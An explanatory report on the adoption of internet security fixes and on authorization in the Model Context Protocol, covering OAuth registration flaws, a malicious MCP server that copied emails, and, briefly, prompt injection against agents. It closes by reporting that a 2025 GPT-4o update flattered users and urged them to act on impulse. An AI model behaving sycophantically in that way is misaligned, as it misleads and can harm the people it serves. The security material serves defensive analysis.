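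*The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2026) counted no post-quantum certificates on the public web as of May 2026. Google plans for companies that already run Certificate Transparency logs to issue the first public ones in early 2027, and for other certificate authorities to join from the third quarter (*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, 2026). Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March, but it still needs Google's approval before Chrome will accept them.

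Issuing the new certificates won't protect anyone at first. Suppose bank.example gets one while Chrome still accepts the old kind. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out the key of any old authority on Chrome's list and forge an ordinary certificate for the bank. In *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap*, Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026) propose fixing this in stages. A site could first use a header like the one for HSTS to tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates for its name. As with HSTS, a browser's first visit would be unprotected, and a site that later had problems couldn't easily go back to the old certificates.

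Chrome would later stop trusting all the old authorities. There are far fewer authorities than websites, and an authority can put a post-quantum signature on a site's certificate without the site changing its key. For servers that can hold only one certificate, Benjamin and DeBlasio would put the new signature in an extension of an ordinary certificate, where old software should ignore it. Once Chrome stopped trusting the old authorities, sites with post-quantum keys would be safe from forged certificates, and other sites would keep working.

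In the last stage, Chrome would require post-quantum keys from every site and refuse TLS 1.2, which can't support them. Benjamin and DeBlasio expect reaching this stage to take "a very, very long time", because every remaining server has to change first.

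## What separated the fixes that spread from those that stalled

HTTPS and DNSSEC both date from the 1990s. Chrome users now load nearly every page over HTTPS, but fewer than one domain name in ten uses DNSSEC.

| Fix | Standard | Latest coverage | Latest enforcement | Who pays | Who benefits | Gatekeeper | If the protection is missing or broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000, in use from 1995 | 95–99% of pages opened in Chrome | Chrome asks before opening public sites over HTTP (October 2026) | Site owner or host | Site owner and visitors | Browser makers | Warning, or a block if the site uses HSTS |
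| Certificate Transparency | 2013 | Every new certificate that Chrome accepts | Chrome, Apple and Firefox reject certificates without receipts | Certificate authorities | Domain owners | Browser makers | Block |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | 93.9% of Cloudflare's web traffic, including QUIC (third quarter of 2026) | None, since browsers still accept TLS 1.2 | Browser makers and server operators | Site owner and visitors | Browser makers and hosting networks | Return to TLS 1.2, unless the browser detects interference |
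| Route origin validation | 2013 | 70.3% of routes (September 2026) | 26.6% of the vantage points APNIC tests (February 2026) | Address holders and the networks that check | Address holders and their users | The largest carriers, in part | Accepts a route with no record, rejects one that contradicts a record |
| DMARC | 2015 | About 46% of the million most popular domains (July 2026) | 46.9% of those records ask for quarantine or rejection | Domain owner | Recipients, and owners whose names scammers forge | Google, Yahoo and Microsoft | Receiver decides |
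| DNSSEC | 1997, redesigned 2005 | About 7% of names (2025) | Resolvers of roughly 40% of users (November 2026) | Domain owner, DNS host and resolver operator | Users of signed names | None for .com | Accepts unsigned names, blocks bad signatures |
| BGPsec | 2017 | Almost none | Almost none | Every network on the path | Address holder, once the whole path signs | None | Accepts the unsigned route |

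The coverage figures count different things, such as page loads, routes and names, but a common measure wouldn't close the widest gap. DNSSEC's share is still only about 10% when weighted by lookups on Cloudflare's resolver.

### How a security protocol gets its first users

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models each user as weighing a fixed cost of adoption against a benefit that grows as others adopt. A protocol spreads unaided only if each successive user gains more than the cost when they join. If no user would gain by going first, nobody starts, even though many would gain if they all adopted together.

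Suppose publishing a security record takes a domain owner 3 units of effort. The record is worth 1 unit to the owner even if nobody checks it, and up to 8 more in proportion to the share of users whose providers check it.

| Share of users whose providers check | Benefit to the owner | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 4.2 | +1.2 |
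| 100% | 9.0 | +6.0 |

Publishing is worthwhile for an owner only once more than (3 − 1) / 8, or 25%, of users have providers that check. If twenty small providers with 1% of users each started checking, every owner would still be better off waiting. A single provider with 40% of users would be enough to pass the threshold. A subsidy can also start adoption, but it has to exceed 2 if no providers check.

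The 25% figure assumes that each additional user adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add much more than later ones. With their formula and the same numbers, publishing is worthwhile once about 0.2% of users have providers that check. Measuring costs and benefits in units twice as large changes the result to about 3%. The model can therefore show whether a subsidy or a gatekeeper encourages or discourages adoption, but it can't predict the percentage at which a real protocol will begin to spread widely.

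Like the newswire editor, a receiver that rejects everything unsigned also loses genuine messages, and it loses the most at the start, when few senders sign. In 2006 the internet had no general way for receivers to learn which senders sign everything, and Ozment and Schechter hoped that signed DNS records would provide one. HSTS later provided one for websites and DMARC's "reject" policy provided one for mail, both without requiring DNSSEC. BGPsec has no equivalent in use, so a router can't distinguish an attacker's unsigned route from a genuine one that passed through a network that hasn't upgraded.

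Ozment and Schechter list six ways to win the first adopters. A government or industry body can require all users, or only some, to adopt the protocol. Designers can bundle it with something people already want, or make it useful inside a single organisation. Fax machines spread because companies first bought them to connect their own offices. Likely adopters can also agree to adopt the protocol together, and a sponsor can pay part of the cost.

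Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for controlling a remote computer, spread in the same way and largely replaced telnet, which sent passwords unencrypted. An organisation's administrator could change both ends of the connection and get the full benefit almost at once. Rosasco and Larochelle found in *Lessons from the Success of SSH* that network effects were not a significant obstacle, and that SSH matched telnet's functions and was easier to use. Secure file transfer programs were far less successful.

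A protocol that catches on inside organisations won't necessarily spread beyond them. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, became common in the private networks that employees use to reach their company's systems. The company gives each employee software with the keys for one server. That arrangement gives outsiders no reason to adopt IPsec, and they would have to find their own way to distribute keys.

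Ozment and Schechter applied their list to DNSSEC. They expected a US federal requirement, subsidised software and bundling with email security to be "sufficient to ensure the widespread adoption of DNSSEC" among those who would benefit, though they couldn't say how fast. They also thought registrars would offer it when customers asked, and that one willing registrar would be enough because customers could switch. Few customers asked. The Dutch and Swedish registries got much better results by paying registrars directly.

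### The Internet Architecture Board's success factors

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) studied why protocols in general succeed, defining success as meeting the original goals and being widely used. From eight case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, they concluded that two factors matter most at the start. The protocol must meet a real need, ideally with benefits that exceed costs for every organisation that has to change something. It must also be incrementally deployable, meaning that early adopters benefit even when the rest of the internet hasn't adopted it.

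Free code and open specifications are the next most important factors, especially when rival protocols offer similar benefits. Technical quality matters surprisingly little. IPX was arguably a better design than the Internet Protocol at first, but the Internet Protocol had freely available code. Security doesn't determine early success either, because attackers often take an interest only after a protocol becomes popular, but it can determine whether the protocol survives. Thaler and Aboba mention early online games that attracted players and then failed because they weren't protected well enough against cheating.

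DNSSEC stalled even though, as APNIC pointed out in 2023, it had many of the recommended features. It did one job, its records were ordinary DNS records, and resolvers that didn't support it kept working. A domain's owner could sign it without waiting for neighbouring domains. But the benefit to the owner was too small to justify the work and the risk of an outage.

Slow adoption makes the list harder to apply. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging a protocol. Ten years after the standard for route origin validation was published, fewer than half of IPv4 routes had the necessary records. The share later rose to 70%, so even ten years can be too soon to judge.

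### Benefit to the first adopter

Enabling HTTPS protected a site's visitors the same day, and installing the 2008 port randomization patch protected a DNS resolver's users just as quickly. A network that adopts BGPsec alone gets almost no benefit. These cases fit the rule that early adopters need an immediate benefit.

But HTTPS offered that benefit for twenty years before most page loads used it. Many site owners thought the benefit too small to justify buying and installing a certificate. Network operators in Indonesia signed most of their routes before the national exchange began rejecting invalid ones. Signing only required filling in a form on a website, so even a modest or distant benefit could justify it. A useful test of a fix is therefore whether the benefit to its first adopters outweighs the money and effort they put in.

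DNSSEC also shows that widespread checking doesn't guarantee a large benefit from signing. About 40% of users have resolvers that check signatures, which would be enough in the example above. But if universal checking added only 4 to an owner's benefit instead of 8, the owner would gain 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, less than the 3 needed to justify signing. A smaller benefit is plausible because TLS already catches most misdirected web connections. APNIC calls this "latecomer syndrome" because applications already had ways to work without trustworthy DNS answers by the time DNSSEC was ready.

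### Automation

Let's Encrypt is the best evidence that automation helped adoption, since free certificates alone had not produced a comparable rise. Registries that host route records took over similar work for owners signing routes. In both cases, the owner could get a working setup using one program or web form.

Automating only part of the job achieves much less than automating all of it. Cloudflare's one-click DNSSEC signing left many domains without a DS record, because owners still had to copy it to the registrar. Moving a company from DMARC's "none" policy to "reject" is also hard to automate, because someone has to find out whether an unfamiliar server belongs to a scammer or to the firm that sends the company's invoices.

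Automation also can't make people want a fix. The largest technology companies could easily have automated DNSSEC, but they left their main domains unsigned. Automation helped HTTPS so much because many website owners already had some reason to adopt it but had been put off by the work.

### Gatekeepers

Browser makers got nearly all certificate authorities to log their certificates, and mailbox providers got millions of domain owners to publish DMARC records. But others haven't always followed when large companies adopted a fix. After Comcast and Google began checking DNSSEC signatures, most domain owners still didn't sign their domains.

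Fixes spread when a gatekeeper penalized those who did not adopt them, and stalled when it didn't. Google's resolver resolves an unsigned domain name normally, so its owner loses nothing. Chrome, however, puts "Not secure" beside an HTTP address, and Gmail may refuse a bulk sender's unauthenticated mail. Site owners and senders face these penalties every day, even if no one ever attacks them. Ozment and Schechter count avoiding a penalty as a "compliance benefit", which even the first adopter gets in full.

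Domain owners who act to avoid a penalty usually stop once they have avoided it. If a mailbox provider refuses mail from domains without a DMARC record, an owner can avoid those refusals by publishing a record set to "none". Moving to "reject" brings no further benefit from the provider, so the owner will do it only if blocking forgeries is worth the extra trouble. More than half of the popular domains with DMARC records have stopped at "none".

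Registry discounts for DNSSEC had similarly narrow effects at Loopia and KPN, though PCExtreme later signed domain names that earned it no discount. In *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Trammell (2019) warns that payments have to reward signatures that work, because companies can easily game indirect measures.

A gatekeeper could ask for more, but some of the disruption would fall on its own users. People blame Gmail when a receipt doesn't arrive, and Trammell explains that if only one browser refuses unsafe sites, users tend to conclude that the browser is broken. The main browser makers avoided this by acting together to drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, and they waited until few connections used them. Google likewise held back Chrome's default HTTP warning until most users would rarely see it. Gatekeepers are therefore better at finishing a change than at forcing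 one through while it would still break a lot.

### Harmless failure

Trammell analyzes the fear of outages by comparing the chance that a security check stops an attack with the chance that it blocks something harmless. Suppose a resolver handles ten million lookups a day, of which one returns a forgery and 100 return faulty signatures because of honest mistakes. The check correctly rejects all 101, but 100 of them were harmless. The operator hears from customers who couldn't open a site, but probably not from the one the check protected. Trammell adds that operators are more tempted to switch the check off when someone else made the mistake and they can't fix it themselves.

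This fits the early history of DNSSEC, when a faulty key at nasa.gov became a problem for the internet provider whose customers were trying to reach the site. It also fits the recent growth in route validation. According to Trammell, the network engineer Job Snijders traced a "snowball effect" to a small Dutch operator that announced it was rejecting invalid routes and that nothing bad had happened. Better tools had made mistakes rarer, and other operators could see that the risk was lower than they had feared.

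However, a fix doesn't always have to fail harmlessly to spread. An expired certificate on a site with HSTS locks visitors out, and Chrome rejects certificates without transparency receipts, yet both fixes are among the most successful. BGPsec fails harmlessly, because routers fall back to unsigned routes, but almost nobody uses it. Attackers can also exploit that fallback.

Failing closed works for HTTPS partly because the person responsible for a failure is also harmed by it and can fix it. A site owner who forgets to renew a certificate loses visitors and can fix the problem in minutes. During the .de outage, the registry made the mistake, but the owners of .de sites lost visitors and could not repair the registry's signatures. Resolver operators had to decide whether to suspend the checks.

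### Mandates

Orders have worked when the body issuing them controlled the people who had to act. US federal agencies, for example, had to adopt HTTPS with HSTS, and later DMARC with a "reject" policy. Both requirements are stricter than what browser makers and mailbox providers ask of everyone else.

Such orders haven't reliably led people outside their reach to adopt a fix. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and the merchants complied. But in 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates, when .com alone had 40 million names. The merchants' adoption gave a blogger or a newspaper no reason to encrypt. Government purchasing rules failed more completely for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that many governments backed as the successor to the Internet Protocol. APNIC describes the public sector's efforts to support OSI as ineffectual.

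Mandates also slip when too many people aren't ready, as the payment card industry's did with TLS 1.0.

### Removing the old method

The POODLE attack showed that downgrade attacks remain possible as long as the old method works. Thaler adds that running two protocols side by side doubles the number of places to attack.

Removing support for the old behavior has usually followed adoption of the fix instead of causing it. Developers dropped old TLS versions and the workaround for faulty DNS servers only once few sites or servers still needed them. Certificate Transparency is the main exception, because Chrome could set a deadline for a limited number of certificate authorities. Setting one for the owners of 159 million .com names would be much harder.

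Fixes spread most consistently when adopting them took little money or effort and doing nothing carried a visible penalty for the person who had to act, though no single condition separates the successes from the failures. HTTPS met the first of these conditions from 2015 and the second from 2017. DNSSEC has met neither, except in a few national registries. Route signing spread mainly because it became so easy and inexpensive to adopt, and DMARC adoption went no further than the penalties required.

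### Whether security should have come first

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, doubts that the early designers would have done better to build security in, despite how hard it is to add later. Researchers published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and RSA a year later, while he was trying to finish the protocols. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, he recalls that he had already spent five years on the project and wanted to see whether it would work. Most early users were students, and he thinks many would have lost their keys and locked themselves out, in which case the network might never have caught on.

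Trammell writes that when many internet protocols were designed, computers also couldn't handle the cryptography and laws restricted its distribution. Thaler and Aboba partly support Cerf, since they found that many successful protocols wouldn't pass the IETF's review today. Their cases show that insecure protocols can succeed, but they can't show that a secure internet would have failed, because nobody built one at the time. OSI lost to the Internet Protocol despite official backing, but APNIC attributes this mainly to the Internet Protocol's simplicity and free code, so OSI's defeat is weak evidence about whether security hinders adoption.

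Waiting also had a downside. *Trust Zones* (Clark and claffy, 2020) traces the false-route problem to a 1982 document about a predecessor of BGP. More than forty years later, most networks still can't detect a forged path. Cerf told the newspaper that security "is retrofittable into the internet", citing HTTPS and two-factor logins. A website and its visitors can adopt either without changing the network between them. Routing and naming have been much harder to repair.

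It takes less work to launch a simple protocol that leaves room for later repairs, and a version number for this purpose takes only a few bits. Thaler and Aboba cite the first versions of SSH and of Wi-Fi encryption, which had serious flaws but succeeded because engineers could replace the faulty parts. Thaler advises designers to plan for a protocol's replacement from the start, and to develop and test the messages two computers will use to agree on the new version.

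Version numbers and reserved fields are easy to add to a protocol but may not work when engineers need them. Every Internet Protocol packet begins with a four-bit version number, but this proved inadequate for telling the versions apart when engineers introduced IPv6. Thomson and Pauly report that local networks had to mark IPv6 traffic with a different code outside the packet. Reserving a field for an unknown purpose can also cause trouble. Thaler gives the example of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, whose designers included a "security" field without an adequate idea of how anyone would use it.

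Room for an upgrade also doesn't give anyone a reason to install it. DNSSEC and BGPsec both work alongside older equipment, and both stalled.

Cerf's argument is persuasive against requiring every user to manage keys in 1983, but less so against simpler measures. Resolvers could have used unpredictable query numbers and ports from the beginning, which requires no keys. SSH avoids central key distribution by accepting a server's key on the first connection and remembering it. Thaler and Aboba note that experts criticised this "leap of faith" but users liked it. This approach suits people who return to the same few servers, but it would have done little to secure routes, which reach a network through a chain of other networks.

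With HSTS, a site sends a short header to indicate that it always uses encryption. The web could also have had this earlier, but the standard came out 17 years after Netscape released SSL. By then, browsers had to allow for the possibility that any site might still need HTTP.

### How far the evidence goes

Seven fixes are a small sample, and they are not independent. The same few browser makers pushed HTTPS, Certificate Transparency and TLS 1.3, so those three successes may partly reflect the unusual concentration of the browser market. A reviewer of Trammell's draft raised a related problem by asking whether its cases were about optional security or about security "later". In all four cases security was both optional and added later, so they can't show which caused the difficulty.

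Causes also overlap within each case. Trammell credits much of the growth of HTTPS to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, which persuaded website operators and browser makers that the threat was real. Let's Encrypt, Chrome's warnings and the hosting companies' decisions all followed within five years. Public alarm can't be enough by itself, since Kaminsky's attack caused widespread alarm in 2008 and few owners signed their domains. But it may explain why so many companies worked on HTTPS at the same time.

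Hindsight makes these explanations look stronger than they are. Ozment and Schechter predicted from a careful analysis of incentives that DNSSEC would spread. In June 2019 APNIC applied similar reasoning to routing, where costs and benefits seemed badly aligned, and concluded that new proposals to secure BGP appeared "doomed to the same fate as their predecessors". Coverage of routes has since reached 70%. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort an analysis of incentives, and the routing forecast suggests that pessimism can too.

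Adoption figures also don't measure the harm a fix prevents. To estimate that for routing, researchers would need to know how many hijacks occurred before and after networks began rejecting invalid routes. Clark and claffy say the total is unclear because victims have reasons to keep quiet. They describe a study that used patterns in networks' routing announcements over five years to identify about 400 of the roughly 70,000 active networks as highly likely to be repeat hijackers, and another 400 as probable ones. These counts are estimates of the number of attackers and don't measure what the victims lost.

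## Adding authorization to the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI agents to outside tools such as databases and email accounts, in November 2024. The first version had no standard way for a tool to check who was calling it. A new version added one four months later. By comparison, the first standard for signing DNS answers came more than a decade after DNS. But in a 2026 study, about 40% of the MCP servers that researchers found on the public internet required no login or key.

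### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant which customers have unpaid invoices, and the invoices are in an online accounting service, books.example. A language model only produces text, so it can't open the service itself. The application around the model contains an MCP client, and the accounting company runs an MCP server.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server replies with a list that describes each tool, such as "find_invoices", and the inputs it needs.
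2. The application passes the list to the model along with the employee's question.
3. The model writes a request to run find_invoices with the status "unpaid".
4. The client sends the request to the server, which searches the accounts and returns the results.
5. The application gives the results to the model, which writes an answer.

Before MCP, each application might need a separate connection to each tool. Now an accounting company can write one server that works with every application that supports MCP.

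An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, where the application starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server receives requests over HTTP, so anyone who knows its address can send it one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the core specification did not yet include authentication (establishing who is calling) or authorization (deciding what the caller may do), and developers could agree on their own methods. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the omission to MCP's origins as a tool for local use.

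### Authorization as an option

The version of March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopted OAuth, an existing web standard. OAuth lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without handing over the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure, which for the accounting example works like this:

1. The assistant sends a request to books.example. The server refuses it and points to its authorization server, which handles logins.
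2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the login page in the employee's browser.
3. The employee logs in and approves the assistant's access.
4. The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the assistant's callback address.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in every later request.

Later versions changed the details.

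| Version | Authorization | How an unknown application gets an ID |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not in the specification | Left to developers |
| March 2025 | Optional, with OAuth | Dynamic Client Registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Optional, with each token valid for one server only | The same |
| November 2025 | Optional | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended, the old method allowed |
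| July 2026 | Optional, with a check on who issued the code | The same, but the old method deprecated |

The June 2025 rule matters when two MCP servers share an authorization server. Without the rule, a dishonest operator of one server could take a token that a user had sent there and use it to access the other server.

The July 2026 check protects a client that uses many authorization servers. A dishonest server might trick the client into sending it a code from an honest one, so the client must now compare the issuer's name in the reply with the name it recorded at the start. If an authorization server has announced that it includes its name, the client must reject a reply without one, much as a browser refuses an unencrypted connection to a site that uses HSTS. If the server has made no such announcement, the client accepts a reply without a name, so the check fails open for older servers.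 The maintainers expect a later version to make the name compulsory.

New rules reach the official software quickly. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that the four main software development kits (SDKs) for building clients and servers supported the July version by the end of its first day. But a new SDK release doesn't change a server that was installed a year earlier and never updated. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than its successor. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warned that older servers may not have kept up with revisions that arrive every few months.

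Kale also argues that the July version moves security work from the protocol to developers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), MCP no longer keeps track of sessions. A server that needs to remember earlier calls now gives the client an identifier to send back, and the server's developer has to make sure that one customer can't use another's identifier.

### Two ways to register an application

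The assistant needs an ID before it can ask for access. With most web services, a developer registers an application by hand and receives an ID. That is impractical for MCP, because an application's developer can't know in advance which servers its users will want. The March 2025 version therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which is automatic:

1. The assistant sends its name and callback address to the authorization server.
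2. The authorization server stores them and returns a new ID.
3. The assistant uses that ID when it asks for access.

A scammer can also register an application called "AI Assistant" with a callback address at crook.example, then send the employee a link to the genuine login page of books.example. If she logs in and approves, the authorization server sends the code to crook.example, and the scammer exchanges it for a token that gives access to her account.

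PKCE is an OAuth defence against stolen codes. The client makes up a secret, sends a hash of it with the login request, and must produce the secret to redeem the code, so a thief who intercepts someone else's code can't redeem it. PKCE doesn't help here, because the scammer started the request and knows the secret.

An authorization server could accept only certain callback addresses. But Bucknall and colleagues explain that critics thought DCR left too much to developers of MCP servers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. Choosing which addresses to accept is hard even for an expert, because a legitimate new web application also registers an address that the server has no record of.

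The November 2025 version recommended Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) instead. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the method:

1. The assistant's developer publishes a file at an HTTPS address, such as https://assistant.example/client.json. The file contains the application's name and its permitted callback addresses.
2. The assistant gives the file's address as its ID.
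3. The authorization server downloads the file. It checks that the ID in the file matches the address and that the file lists the callback address in the request.
4. The authorization server shows the user the application's name and asks for approval.

A scammer can't use the assistant's ID to send a code to crook.example, because the file at assistant.example doesn't list that address. He can publish his own file, but his ID then contains his own domain, which a cautious server can refuse. In the words of the proposal on the Model Context Protocol website, "trust flows from the client's domain". CIMD therefore depends on HTTPS and, like HTTPS, doesn't stop a scammer with a lookalike domain. It is also weaker for programs on the user's own computer, because their callback address is on that computer and a malicious program there can try to collect the code.

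Clients that support every method should use an ID they already have, then Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), then Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), and ask the user to enter an ID only if these all fail. A scammer can ignore this order and use DCR wherever an authorization server still accepts it, even if every legitimate application has moved to CIMD. As with SSL 3.0, the weakness remains until servers turn off the old method.

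### How many servers check, and how well

Zhou and colleagues found candidate servers through two search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent each candidate an MCP greeting, kept those that answered correctly, and then narrowed the list to servers whose OAuth logins they could test from start to finish.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Possible MCP servers in the search engines | 28,715 |
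| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Live servers that used OAuth | 2,428 |
| OAuth servers that advertised DCR | 1,118 |
| Servers the team could test fully | 119 |

The largest groups removed in the last step were 387 duplicates and 316 servers with strict company access controls. The team left out OAuth servers without DCR because someone would have had to register with each one by hand.

To test each server, the researchers connected an ordinary MCP client to it and recorded the traffic. They then altered requests to see what the server would accept, for example by registering a callback address like one an attacker would use. They confirmed every flaw by hand, used their own accounts, and stopped before taking over anyone else's account.

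Of the 119 servers tested, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration. At 114 of these, anyone could register any callback address without identifying themselves. All 119 offered dynamic client registration (DCR) and let outsiders complete a login, so the 96.6% rate does not apply to the 54% of OAuth servers that advertised no DCR. It may be too high even for those that did, since companies with strict access controls may have been more careful about registration. The 115 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study.

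All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 81 of them let a client omit PKCE or use a weak form of it. Security flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. The registration flaw is more closely tied to MCP, because the MCP specification had recommended open registration to developers who might otherwise never have offered it. The team obtained official identifiers for nine vulnerabilities, seven of which were of this type.

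Of the 7,973 live servers in Zhou and colleagues' study, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) reports that 91.8% of the internet-facing servers it found lacked OAuth, but that figure includes servers that require a fixed key and so aren't open to everyone. Counted the same way, about 70% of Zhou and colleagues' servers lacked OAuth. The remaining gap must come from the two teams finding different servers or detecting OAuth differently. *Exposed by Design* also reports a closer audit of 414 servers, of which 380 had at least one weakness in authentication.

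Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A count of open servers gives that database the same weight as a demonstration. Neither study covers servers behind company firewalls.

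### The dispute over local servers

MCP's OAuth rules don't apply to servers on the user's own computer. To start one, the application reads a command from its configuration and passes it to the operating system. In April 2026 the security company OX Security objected that the official SDKs do this without checking the command, so anyone who can influence the configuration can run any program. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

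OX Security proposed that the SDKs run only commands on an approved list, or only servers with a manifest, a published description that the client can verify before starting the server. Anthropic declined and called the existing behaviour "expected". MCP relies on the configuration being trustworthy, so in Anthropic's view the developer of the host application must prevent outsiders from changing it. The maintainers later clarified this in MCP's security policy, which lists behaviours they consider intentional.

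Anthropic's position is reasonable for a desktop program that only its owner configures, since someone who can already edit the owner's files has other ways to do harm. It is less convincing for a web application that lets visitors add servers through a form, and several of the flaws OX Security reported were in such applications. Each developer has to discover and fix the problem separately.

OX Security, which sells protection against such flaws, claimed that a single change to the SDKs would have protected millions of users instantly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the manifest rule would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and client developers would have had to enforce them. An approved list of commands would have broken less but given weaker protection. One of the vulnerabilities OX Security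 listed gets around this restriction by using the options of a permitted command.

Under the November 2025 version, clients were already supposed to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). Asking for consent doesn't break anything, but it works only if the user can tell a harmful command from a normal one.

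### The comparison with internet protocols

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could build up a security deficit like the internet's. Both MCP and the internet have network effects, so people are reluctant to adopt a secure version that cuts off servers or applications they already use. The researchers cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP launched. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

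The researchers derive three measures for MCP from the history of HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of servers, as Let's Encrypt did with certificates. The official SDKs could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies or government agencies could require certification for critical servers. These measures can spread a security feature only after the specification defines it, and the researchers think it does not yet define many critical features.

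Certification would have to cover more than logins. In one reported case, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. OAuth would not have prevented this, because the users had chosen to give the server access. OAuth also does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an agent reads.

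Bucknall and colleagues state that they have not empirically established that MCP has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one are present. Zhou and colleagues' survey is some evidence that a deficit already exists, though the number of harmless demonstrations makes its size hard to estimate.

They also suggest assuming that agent protocols will face at least as much difficulty as the internet has. That seems too pessimistic for authorization. The owner of the exposed customer database could have protected it by requiring a key, without the cooperation from others that a network adopting BGPsec needs. The assumption is more plausible for attacks on the models themselves, for which no reliable technical fix exists yet.

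### Eight companies and two lead maintainers

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over MCP, with six core maintainers below them. All of them work for the foundation's eight top-tier members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the original projects, can each veto changes to the charter.

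The IETF chooses most of its leaders through a committee of ten randomly selected participants, and twenty eligible participants can start proceedings to remove a leader. MCP's community has no comparable power. Companies have a lot of influence at the IETF too, since they pay many of the people who write its standards.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge a tension between their two concerns. A small group could adopt a security fix faster than a body that needs broad agreement, but the small group could also reject a fix that doesn't suit its members' employers. They don't allege that anyone has abused this power.

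MCP's maintainers replaced their recommended registration method after eight months, while DNSSEC's designers needed eight years to publish a workable redesign. The concentration of authority over MCP may explain only part of this speed, because MCP was also much younger and had fewer installations. In the dispute over local servers, that concentration meant OX Security had few people to persuade, but nowhere to appeal when Anthropic declined its request.

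### Who could make servers change

The operator of an MCP server has to run or rent an authorization server. If the data belong to the operator, as a company's own invoices do, the operator also benefits at once. These incentives are closer to those for HTTPS than to those for DNSSEC. The incentives for moving from DCR to CIMD are weaker. Publishing the metadata file takes an application's developer very little work, but the developer gains little until authorization servers accept it, and the operators of those servers can't turn off DCR until most applications have published one.

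The companies that make the main AI applications are the obvious ones to enforce authorization, and several of them sit on the foundation's board. They could agree to warn users about servers without authorization, or to stop connecting to them after a set date, as browser makers did with TLS 1.0. But they have a weaker reason to act than browser makers had. Chrome's warnings protect the person who sees them, whereas connecting an AI application to an open customer database puts the customers in it at risk, and they may never have used the application. The application also can't distinguish a server left open by mistake from one that is open on purpose, such as a public weather service.

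If the application makers instead required CIMD, an operator could comply by adding it and leaving open registration switched on, much as domain owners satisfied Gmail's rule by publishing a DMARC policy of "none". Companies that supply ready-made OAuth software could do more about that flaw. Zhou and colleagues think many developers use DCR because such software already includes it. If suppliers restricted callback addresses by default, new servers would be safer even if their developers didn't know about the problem.

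No government requires any of this yet. The US standards institute NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has so far supported a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents and a request for comments on their security. A federal purchasing rule could build on that work, but it would directly bind only agencies and their suppliers.

MCP's maintainers now give at least twelve months' notice before they remove a deprecated feature, so they cannot remove Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) from the specification before July 2027. Existing servers will still accept it after that unless their operators turn it off.

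## Adding safeguards to AI models after release

OAuth can confirm that an AI assistant has permission to access an account, but it doesn't affect what the model does with that access. Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through training, and they often discover faults only after people have started using it. Their options for fixing those faults depend on where the model runs.

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, and users send it text over the internet. The provider can change the model for all its users within a day or so. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can later publish a better version, but that doesn't change the copies people already have.

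### Withdrawing a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

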